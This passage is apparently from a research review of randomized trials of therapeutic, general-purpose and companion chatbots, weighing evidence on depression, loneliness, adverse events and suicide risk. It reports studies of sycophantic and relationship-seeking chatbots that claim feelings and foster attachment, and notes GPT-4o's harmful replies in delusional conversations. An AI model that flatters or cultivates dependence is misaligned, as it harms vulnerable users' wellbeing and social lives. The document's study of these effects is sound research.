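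The evidence for chatbots is less direct. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, reports an effect on depression of 0.98 standard deviations in a pilot trial that used a waiting list as the control, and 0.44 in a trial that compared Woebot with a self-help e-book. Because these were different trials, something other than the control group may explain the difference. In another trial, Woebot was no worse than group therapy led by a clinician.

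Defenders of waiting-list control groups reply that many people would otherwise be waiting. Kuta and colleagues cite average waits of more than three months for mental health care, and almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment. For people in that position, waiting is the right comparison, and Therabot's 3.5-point result is a good reason to try it. Even if a trial's waiting list makes people put off other steps, real waiting lists may do so too.

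But waiting in a trial differs from waiting in ordinary life. Kuta and colleagues told their questionnaire group not to use any chatbot for psychological help, whereas someone in a real queue can open ChatGPT the same evening. For people like the chatbot users in the Essen survey, who mostly chose ChatGPT, the useful comparison is between a therapeutic chatbot and ChatGPT, which among these five trials only Kuta and colleagues made. (Trials of everyday chatbots in the general public are a separate body of research.)

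### Pooled estimates

Reviewers combine trials to estimate effects more precisely, but the result depends on which trials they include. Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026), in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, collected 14 reviews published up to March 2026. One, covering 32 studies, found that chatbots reduced depression and general anxiety by 0.29 standard deviations each. For people like McFadyen and colleagues' participants, the reduction in depression would be about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9. Another review, of trials in young people, found an effect of 0.61 on depression but a non-significant 0.06 on anxiety. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* similarly found short-term improvements in depression across 14 studies and mixed results for anxiety.

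Of the 32 studies, 13 had passive control groups, 9 had active ones and 8 gave the control group only information. Averaging their results mixes answers to different questions, like averaging ChatMind's 2.7 points with its 0.2 and reporting a benefit of about 1.5. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier reviews for combining control groups in this way and separate them in their own analysis of trials with students.

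The reviewers also judged 13 of the 32 studies to be at high risk of bias, and they found no significant long-term effects. Another review in the collection covered 44,773 participants, but only 127 were in control groups, so its results mostly describe how users changed over time. Many of the trials tested rule-based chatbots, and Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, note that few studies have compared those directly with chatbots that use language models. Tieu and colleagues conclude that the evidence on symptoms is still inconclusive. That seems right for lasting benefits, but there is fairly good evidence of a small short-term effect on depression compared with doing nothing.

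### Dropouts and short trials

Dropouts can make a chatbot look better than it is. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, and 60 improve by 5 points while 40 get worse by 5, so the average improvement is 1 point. If half of those who got worse stop answering questionnaires, the average improvement among the remaining 80 people is 2.5 points. A control group corrects for this only if the same kinds of people leave it at the same rate.

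In Kuta and colleagues' trial, between 35% and 40% of each group did not complete the final questionnaire, and by another count in the same paper, 66% of the ChatMind group dropped out. People who liked AI at the start were more likely to stay. The researchers correctly analysed everyone in the group they had been randomly assigned to, but they had to estimate the missing scores with a statistical model. Such models usually rely on the assumption that people who left were doing about as well as similar people who stayed, which is least likely to be true of people who left because the chatbot was making them worse.

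McFadyen and colleagues did better, with 83% of both groups answering the last weekly survey. They paid participants to answer surveys but not to use the app, so people who stopped using it still had a reason to answer. The Kai trial followed students for three months after treatment, but about 35% of each group had dropped out by then, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

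None of the other trials compared its groups for longer than eight weeks, partly because a waiting-list comparison ends when the control group gets the chatbot. A short trial can end before benefits fade or before slow harms appear, such as a growing reluctance to see other people. Dolan reports that Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. That might be a sign of recovery, or it might keep them from getting help the next time they are in serious trouble. In McFadyen and colleagues' trial, people in both groups became more likely to say they would see a therapist.

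### Whom the trials left out

The researchers in all five trials tried to exclude people in serious danger or under psychiatric care, though they used different criteria.

| Chatbot | Rule on who could take part |
|---|---|
| Therabot | Nobody in treatment for active suicidality, active psychosis or bipolar disorder |
| Kai | Only students with mild to moderate distress |
| Limbic Care | Nobody who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, and nobody in therapy |
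| ChatMind | Nobody in treatment for any psychiatric condition |
| Woebot | Nobody with a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past 12 months |

The Therabot rule comes from the trial's registry entry, as copied in DecenTrialz's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*. As worded, it would admit a suicidal person who was not in treatment. Some participants evidently did have suicidal thoughts. According to a summary of the trial by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal thoughts.

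These rules exclude many of the people whose use of chatbots causes most concern. The rules are easy to defend, because a suicidal person needs help now and it would be wrong to put them on a waiting list or leave them alone with an untested chatbot. Ruth, Owen and Ines, the invented people who were heading for a crisis with or without a chatbot, might all have failed the screening if they had applied in a bad week. A man who believes that number plates carry messages for him might have passed some screenings, but only because nobody asked him about delusions. The trials therefore give reasonable evidence about mildly or moderately depressed volunteers, but almost none about how a chatbot affects someone with a suicide plan or a psychotic illness. They are also unlikely to detect any crises that a chatbot prevented, since probably few people in their control groups were heading for one.

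Suicidal people can take part in trials in the right setting. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, including one pilot randomized trial. The trial tested Jaspr Health, a program built for suicidal patients in emergency departments, and found that it improved the delivery of evidence-based care. Hospital staff were close by, which made the trial ethically easier but also makes it a poor guide to what happens when someone talks to a chatbot alone at home. Better care in the emergency department also doesn't guarantee fewer suicide attempts afterwards. The review includes a study plan for another chatbot, SIMON, but no results.

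Research on general-purpose models has the same gap. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found 66 studies, of which 11 concerned suicidality and 5 schizophrenia or psychosis. Only 7 of the 66 involved live use of a model, and the rest relied on invented cases or existing records.

Kelly (2026) reported in July, in *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, that several trials of Therabot in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. At least one newer study, of 15 people who use cannabis, still excludes anyone with current psychosis or a moderate to high risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to Veeva's *Use of a Generative AI (Gen AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression*.

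### What counts as an adverse event

In McFadyen and colleagues' trial of Limbic Care, 37% of app users reported an adverse event. In the Kai trial, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), 4 of 336 chatbot users (about 1%) had a brief rise in distress. These rates can't be compared directly to judge which app is safer, because McFadyen and colleagues asked everyone, every week, about any new physical or mental health problem. Their figure therefore includes infections, injuries and family conflicts.

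Their method is good because they asked both groups the same question. In the workbook group, 38% reported an event, so the app did not seem to add any. But the groups were small enough that the app could have raised the share by about 7 percentage points, or lowered it by about 10. A broad question also makes a specific harm hard to detect. If the app had badly upset five people, their reports would be mixed in with those of more than a hundred people who had colds and work stress.

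Only one of the 190 events among app users came with a complaint about the app. That is mildly reassuring, though participants can only guess at what caused an event. In some of their exploratory analyses, McFadyen and colleagues excluded nine people whose symptoms had changed by an extreme amount, because they thought such changes were probably measurement errors. They may be right, but researchers studying harm should examine these people most closely.

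Besides the 15 interventions over safety, staff in the Therabot trial corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The waiting list has no matching count because nobody was reading its members' messages. The trial also tested Therabot together with a watchful clinical team. According to a press release on EurekAlert!, Kai has a team available around the clock, which the system alerts to signs of acute distress. Without these teams, some of the incidents might have ended worse. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, says that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

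In the Woebot trial, a classifier screened everything users typed. It flagged a message as potentially concerning from about a quarter of the people who had the generative version. Flagged messages never went to the language model, and users got an option to view helplines instead. The researchers later checked all 2,207 generated replies and found no breaches of their safety rules. This is good evidence that the screening and the rules worked together as intended, but little evidence of how the model itself would have answered a suicidal message, because the system was designed to keep such messages away from it.

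Reviews don't fill these gaps. Tieu and colleagues recorded more than a dozen features of each review they collected, including its therapeutic approach and delivery platform, but had no category for adverse events. Leung and colleagues list inconsistent reporting of outcomes among the main limitations of the research they reviewed. They conclude that this research can't support routine unsupervised use of general-purpose models in crises or therapy.

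### How little a clean record rules out

Suppose that none of the 106 people who got Therabot had had a serious adverse event. That would sound reassuring, but a small group can easily avoid a rare event by luck. If each user has a risk p, and one person's outcome doesn't affect another's, the chance that n users all avoid the event is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a chatbot led to a serious event in 1% of users, a trial of 106 users would still have about a 34% chance (0.99¹⁰⁶) of recording none.

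When no serious events occur among n people, statisticians usually set the upper limit on the risk at the value of p for which the chance of seeing no events is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is very small. This shortcut is called the rule of three. For 106 people, it gives about 2.8%, so zero events would be compatible with a serious event in up to 28 of every 1,000 users. The same figure is an upper limit on the share of users whom the chatbot harmed in this way, since that share can't exceed the risk with the chatbot.

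Researchers did report no serious adverse events in three of the trials.

| Chatbot | Users with no serious events | Highest risk still compatible with this |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot, generative version | 81 | 3.7% |
| Limbic Care | 322 | 0.9% |
| Kai | 336 | 0.9% |
| All three together | 739 | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.4% would mean 4,000 serious events among a million users. The true risk may be far lower, or zero, but these trials can't show that. The limits are also valid only if the researchers heard about every serious event. Only 267 of the 322 Limbic Care users answered the final survey, and counting only them raises that trial's limit to 1.1%.

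More participants would lower these limits, but only for the kind of people who took part. If a chatbot brought on a crisis in 5% of users who had recently made a suicide plan and in nobody else, researchers who excluded everyone with a plan would record no crises caused by the chatbot, however many people they enrolled.

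## Trials of general-purpose and companion chatbots

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their distress use a general-purpose or companion product. No clinical staff monitor these conversations, and users decide when to start, what to discuss and when to stop, so the trials of Therabot and Kai are a poor guide to what happens to them. Several research groups have now run randomized trials of general-purpose and companion chatbots, mostly recruiting ordinary adults and measuring loneliness and mood. Their results seem to conflict, in large part because they used different comparators and measured outcomes after different lengths of time.

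### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran one of the best-known trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). In one of the personal prompts, the user asked for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

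Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. We can't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain both. The trial can show whether one way of using ChatGPT is better than another, but not whether participants would have been better off without it.

Even the comparison between ways of using the chatbot produced little evidence of an effect. The March 2025 version of the paper reported that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, and that people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice. The abstract of a later revision reports no effects of the assigned conditions. There was already reason to doubt the earlier figures because they compared people who had spent equal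 time with the chatbot, and the mode affected how much time people spent, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore a heavier user than most of the text group, while someone who talked for six minutes was about average for the expressive voice group. Comparing the two brings back differences between people that randomisation had removed.

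Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers randomly assigned only the mode and the topic, and participants chose how long to chat. If a woman's relationship ended in the second week, the breakup might lead her to talk to the chatbot for longer and also make her lonelier in the fourth week, and adjusting for her starting score would not account for this. Distress can therefore confound results even in a randomized trial if researchers analyse something that participants chose for themselves. Randomly assigning people to 5 or 30 minutes a day would be a much better test of heavy use.

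### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's behaviour much more precisely. They studied what happens when a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and revealing more about itself over time.

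Kirk and colleagues adjusted a chatbot's friendliness by changing the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. They used thousands of pairs of friendly and distant replies to train one extra list, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's own numbers makes the replies friendlier, and subtracting it makes them colder. The researchers applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. In their tests, users who asked the chatbot to change its tone could easily undo a written instruction to be warm, but they could hardly shift a strongly steered model. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at +0.28.

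They then ran two linked trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their own emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

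On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. They never found the friendlier versions more helpful. The +0.5 version appealed to people most, while the +1 version seemed to put some of them off.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the friendlier versions were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended and felt about 10 points better understood. Over the month, their sadness at parting grew while their enjoyment fell. At the end of the study, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

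None of this had a detectable effect on psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The average difference in emotional health between people who used the friendlier and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. People who had spent the month discussing their emotions had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse at the end than people who had discussed policy.

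The single-exposure group had almost no contact with the study's chatbot, so it is the closest the study has to a group without one. People who discussed their emotions every weekday did about as well as this group, and people who discussed policy did slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations. (The published confidence interval for that estimate runs from 0.08 to 0.25, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.) Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. That fits the figures, but they did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session trial, and the people who signed up for each may have differed.

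The same research shows that short experiments can miss the effects of regular use. A month after a single session, the version people had talked to made no difference. But after four weeks of regular use, people who had talked to the friendlier versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependency in individuals. They found that 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but were sadder to part from it. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, and for every 11 when the friendlier version is combined with emotional topics. Any fall in liking and any rise in sadness counted, however small, so the pattern does not identify a group of people who were in trouble. More users of the friendlier versions were also likely to show it, because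 average liking fell for those versions and rose for the colder ones.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of chatbot sycophancy with 1,364 Americans. Unlike the *Science* experiments on sycophancy, this trial included a neutral chatbot. People given the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those given the neutral one. The sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family, though they spent no less time with other people and their mood was no different. The trial also had a group without AI, but its main results compare one chatbot with another.

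### Strangers, diaries and word games

The most favourable results come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a set of experiments published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. The experiments compared chatbots with another person, with other technology such as online videos, and with control conditions. People felt less lonely after a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and the drop was about as large as after talking to another person. The chatbot also did better than the other technology, according to Sasin's summary of a talk by De Freitas, which has the same title as the paper.

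According to Knowledge at Wharton, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect. Typing to a machine for 15 minutes therefore can't explain the whole benefit. In another experiment, people who talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

A trial at the University of British Columbia seems to contradict this. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some talked to Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9%, according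 to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing the diary entry did.

Sam's one benefit was that students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the diary, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) also found that people were happier just after discussing a topic with a chatbot than after writing about the same topic alone. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt around the time of a conversation, while Li and colleagues used a general loneliness questionnaire on day 15. A conversation could relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it two weeks later, so both sets of results may be right.

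Which result matters more depends on the person. A student who eats alone every day needs friends, and an hour of relief won't change that. An hour of relief could matter a great deal to someone who is suicidal tonight, but these experiments did not test whether a chatbot can provide it to suicidal people.

Li and colleagues also found the stranger for participants to talk to. Someone awake and frightened at three in the morning has no researcher to find them a willing partner, so the diary may be the more realistic comparison for them. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, notes that students have many chances to meet people and that chatbots might be more valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

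In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. Replika users had a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. Replika may have made them keener to see people, or it may have left them feeling in need of someone. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who replied had kept playing, while only 22% of the Replika users had kept talking to it.

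Replika users who thought of the chatbot as more human also reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that a chatbot affects people's relationships because they see it as human. However, they did not randomly vary how human it seemed, and people who saw it as more human did not score differently on the separate social health scale. People who enjoy Replika may rate it highly on everything, which could also explain the correlation.

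### Ordinary life as the comparator

Two large trials in 2026 compared chatbot use with whatever people would otherwise have been doing, rather than with an assigned activity such as word games, which most people who give up chatbots wouldn't take up.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik) describes a trial in France that asked half of a large sample of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half, the control group, carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample size as 12,365. The first group enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget thinks some conversations may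 have prolonged people's brooding and left them less inclined to go out.

If he is right, the task may have been partly to blame. Anyone who has to discuss their personal life every day for a month may brood more, whether with a chatbot or in a diary. A third group who wrote about the same subjects without AI would have helped separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the task.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and installed a browser extension that blocked 36 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also saw more people. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial. The researchers found no effect on emotional state or general wellbeing.

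This kind of experiment shows what chatbots replace. In about 8% of answers to an open question about social life, participants mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Participants had mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result is therefore mostly about the side effects of getting everyday help from a chatbot.

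Uneven dropout makes the result less certain. About 14% of the two-week group did not complete the trial's final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. If people with busy social lives were the most likely to leave the one-day group, those who stayed would be lonelier on average than the full group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for the dropout.

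The table arranges the main results by comparator.

| Compared with | Chatbot | Length | Result for people who used the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Friendly test chatbot | 15 minutes | About as much relief from loneliness |
| A fellow student | Sam | 2 weeks | No fall in loneliness; it fell among those who texted a student |
| A one-sentence diary | Sam | 2 weeks | Less negative mood after chats; no difference in loneliness |
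| Word games | Replika | 3 weeks | No difference in loneliness or social health |
| Giving up AI | Mainly ChatGPT | 2 weeks | Slightly lonelier; no difference in emotional state |
| Life as usual | Any AI tool | 4 weeks | Lonelier, with lower mood |
| A neutral chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot | 3 weeks | Less satisfied with social contact; no difference in mood |
| Colder versions | Friendlier versions of Llama | 4 weeks | More attached; no difference in psychosocial health |
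| Other modes and topics | ChatGPT | 4 weeks | No clear difference |

Chatbots did best when researchers measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation. Over several weeks, they did no better than a diary or a puzzle, and people who used them as part of ordinary life ended up somewhat lonelier. The finding that they ended up lonelier is fairly convincing because the French and American trials both support it, although one added conversations with AI, the other took AI away, and the two have different weaknesses.

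The Replika trial does not contradict them. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it was likely to detect a difference only if that difference was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The effect of giving up AI was less than a quarter of that. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small and would move a typical person from the 50th to the 54th percentile of loneliness.

### Carrying the results over to people in crisis

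These trials did not aim to recruit people in crisis. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 2.22 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and Kirk and colleagues chose their sample to match the British population. Some participants in such large groups must have been depressed or suicidal, but their outcomes are averaged with everyone else's.

Kirk and colleagues' average result could therefore hide a serious effect on a few people. Suppose that 2% of their participants were starting to lose touch with reality, and that a friendlier chatbot worsened those participants' emotional health by a full standard deviation but didn't affect anyone else. The average would change by only 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05, and the researchers would still have reported no effect on health, as they did. The same would be true if the chatbot had greatly helped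 2% of participants. Participants could press a button during conversations to report harm, and they used it only for technical problems. This is mildly reassuring, but someone who is being convinced by a chatbot that he has a secret mission is unlikely to press it.

Participants also used the chatbots very little. Those in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The trial average adds up to about two and a half hours over the month, which someone in a delusional spiral may spend in one evening. Ibrahim and colleagues ended each conversation after at most 20 turns and erased the chatbot's memory of it, whereas one conversation in the Stanford logs ran to thousands of messages. If the harm comes from lost sleep and from a theory that grows over hundreds of exchanges, these trials had little chance of producing it.

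Participants also talked because researchers had asked them to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial of ChatGPT that used the same three kinds of topic as Fang and colleagues' trial. Before the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, a human or both. The paper concludes that emotional support from AI is better only when people choose it. People who turn to a chatbot in a crisis have usually chosen it, so trials that assign conversations may underestimate how much chatbots help them. But the researchers could not randomly assign that preference, and people who prefer AI may differ in other ways.

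The choice of models is another problem. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Ibrahim and colleagues still used it in 2026. Kirk and colleagues used an even smaller model. In tests with delusional conversations, GPT-4o gave far more harmful replies than its successors, so results from GPT-4o could exaggerate the danger of current models. The French trial and the trial of giving up AI are better in this respect, because participants used whatever products were available in 2026.

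Clinicians should be especially careful with the finding that giving up AI reduces loneliness. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to stop using it for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those who rely on a chatbot most. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes may ring their mother instead, but a patient who has nobody else could be left alone with suicidal thoughts.

The best way to learn about vulnerable people from a general trial is to compare effects by participants' initial symptoms, and to plan the comparison in advance, because researchers who try many subgroups afterwards will find some differences by chance. Most of these trials did little of this. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for initial symptoms, but their main results don't show whether people with worse symptoms responded differently. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to test whether effects were concentrated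 in people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, and found that they were not, but none of these is a symptom. Zhao and colleagues examined prior use, and found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had ChatGPT accounts for longer.

Fang and colleagues examined many personal traits in what they call exploratory analyses. For example, people who tend to avoid their own emotions were lonelier at the end than others who had started out equally lonely. The study had no group that went without the chatbot, so nobody can tell whether those people would have become lonelier anyway.

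Guingrich and Graziano ran the only planned comparison that used mental health. They divided the Replika users into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The two groups reported effects of similar size on their social lives. With so few people, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. It also measured how much people thought Replika had affected their relationships, for better or worse, not whether their symptoms had changed.

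## Experiments on live services and the size needed for rare outcomes

None of the trials described so far could show whether a chatbot changes the number of suicides or suicide attempts. The largest, the French trial, included 12,365 adults and lasted 28 days. At an ordinary suicide rate, about 0.1 deaths would be expected in a trial of that size and length, so the researchers would probably have seen none, whatever effect the chatbots had. To study deaths and attempts, researchers need either far more people or people at much higher risk.

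### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version of its chatbot and counts suicides over a year. With the old version, 14 in every 100,000 users die, which is close to the US rate. The company wants to be able to detect a 25% rise, to 17.5 per 100,000. If p0 is the risk with the old version and p1 the risk with the new one, the number of people it needs in each arm is

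n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)².

The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance, and p1 − p0 is the difference the company hopes to detect. The 1.96 sets the chance of wrongly finding a difference at 5% if the two versions are equally safe. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The table applies the formula to suicides among ordinary users and to suicide attempts in a high-risk group, 5% of whom would attempt suicide within a year.

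| Step | Suicides, ordinary users | Attempts, high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| p0 | 0.00014 | 0.05 |
| p1 (25% higher) | 0.000175 | 0.0625 |
| p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1) | 0.000315 | 0.1061 |
| (p1 − p0)² | 0.000000001225 | 0.00015625 |
| Third row divided by fourth | 257,000 | 679 |
| Multiplied by 7.84, giving n per arm | about 2 million | about 5,300 |
| Expected events in both arms | about 635 | about 600 |

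The two trials differ enormously in size but need a similar number of events. Detecting a 25% rise takes about 600 deaths or attempts, which accumulate much faster among people at high risk.

The formula assumes that the arms are the same size, that researchers follow everyone for the full year, that one person's outcome doesn't affect another's, and that people keep using the version they were given. If half of those assigned to the new version switched to another chatbot on the first day, the 25% rise would shrink to 12.5%, and the trial would need 7.6 million people per arm.

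A trial with a million people per arm would miss a 25% rise in suicides about half the time. Yet at the world's average suicide rate, such a rise among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would mean about 20,000 extra deaths a year.

Only a few services have enough users for a trial that measures deaths. A group of hospitals could recruit the 10,600 high-risk patients needed for the smaller trial, but hospitals don't control what a commercial chatbot writes, so both trials would need a company to take part. High-risk users would be easy to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts that at 1.2 million people. If about 5% of them attempt suicide each year, the smaller trial would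 need less than 1% of one week's total.

Learning what happened to users would be harder, because the company can't tell whether someone who stops writing has recovered, changed apps or died. Researchers would have to survey people afterwards or, with permission, link their accounts to medical and death records.

### Designs open to a large service

The simplest experiment gives a new safety feature to a random half of users. If the feature matters only to people in distress, the company can wait to assign them until they first mention suicide. It might then randomly give each person either its usual reply or one that also asks what makes it hard to ring a helpline. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, developed a tool that tackles such barriers, but they tested its usability rather than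 its effect on suicide. The company should randomise by person rather than by message, because a reply may affect what the same person writes days later.

In a staged rollout, everyone gets the feature eventually and chance decides who gets it first. Companies often release features gradually anyway, so a random order costs them little. But if they start with paying customers or with one country, the early and late groups will differ in other ways. The comparison also ends when the last group gets the feature, so a four-week rollout can't reveal an effect that takes six months to develop. (Sudden model withdrawals, which affect everyone at once, offer a weaker kind of evidence.)

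A company can also keep a small random group on the old version after everyone else has moved. With hundreds of millions of users on the new version, chance hardly affects their suicide rate, so only the small group's size limits what the comparison can detect. Detecting the 25% rise in suicides takes a group of about 900,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. However, the company would have to keep the old version running for a year, and might come to believe that the old version was more dangerous than the new one.

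Some features work only if users opt in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative. If automated systems and then human reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm, the contact gets a brief message asking them to check in, without any details of the chat. Comparing users who set this up with users who don't would be misleading, because people with someone to nominate are probably less isolated. The company can't randomly assign people a trusted contact, but it can randomly choose who sees a prompt to nominate one.

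Imagine that 30% of high-risk users without the prompt set up the feature, and 50% of those with it. Over the next year, 5.0% of the group without the prompt and 4.6% of the group with it attempt suicide. Of every 1,000 people who see the prompt, 300 would have used the feature anyway, 500 still don't use it, and 200 use it because of the prompt. The prompt prevented 4 attempts per 1,000 people, and if all 4 were among those 200, the effect on them is

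0.4 points / (50% − 30%) = 2 percentage points.

This calculation depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the prompt affects people only by getting them to use the feature. A prompt to nominate someone you trust could easily violate this assumption, because a user might close the app and ring that person. If one of the 4 attempts was prevented that way, the feature's effect would be 1.5 points. The calculation also assumes that the prompt puts nobody off using the feature. It gives no estimate for the 500 people who never use the feature, some of whom may have nobody to nominate.

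Encouraging people to use a feature also requires many more participants than assigning them to use it. With encouragement, detecting a fall from 5.0% to 4.6% takes about 45,000 people per arm. If everyone in one arm used the feature and no one in the other could, detecting a fall from 5.0% to 3.0% would take about 1,500 per arm. Making the feature easier to find would help, since the trial depends on the prompt leading more people to use it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warned in September that setting it up could be difficult for someone in crisis.

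### Two trials with suicidal people

Crisis lines have run a randomized trial during live calls. The US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a network of local call centres, planned to train its counsellors in Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training. According to the grant record on Grantome, researchers randomly assigned 18 centres to three training dates over two years, six to each date. Centres still waiting for training served as the control group. Researchers listened silently to calls and planned follow-up interviews with callers.

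*Impact of applied suicide intervention skills training* (2013) reports on 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people to 17 centres in 2008 and 2009. Callers who reached a counsellor with this training were more likely to feel less depressed, suicidal and overwhelmed, and more hopeful, by the end of the call. But the training changed few of the things counsellors did, and it didn't make their assessments of suicide risk more thorough. Callers' improvement was associated with two things the training encouraged, talking about reasons for living and about friends or relatives who might help.

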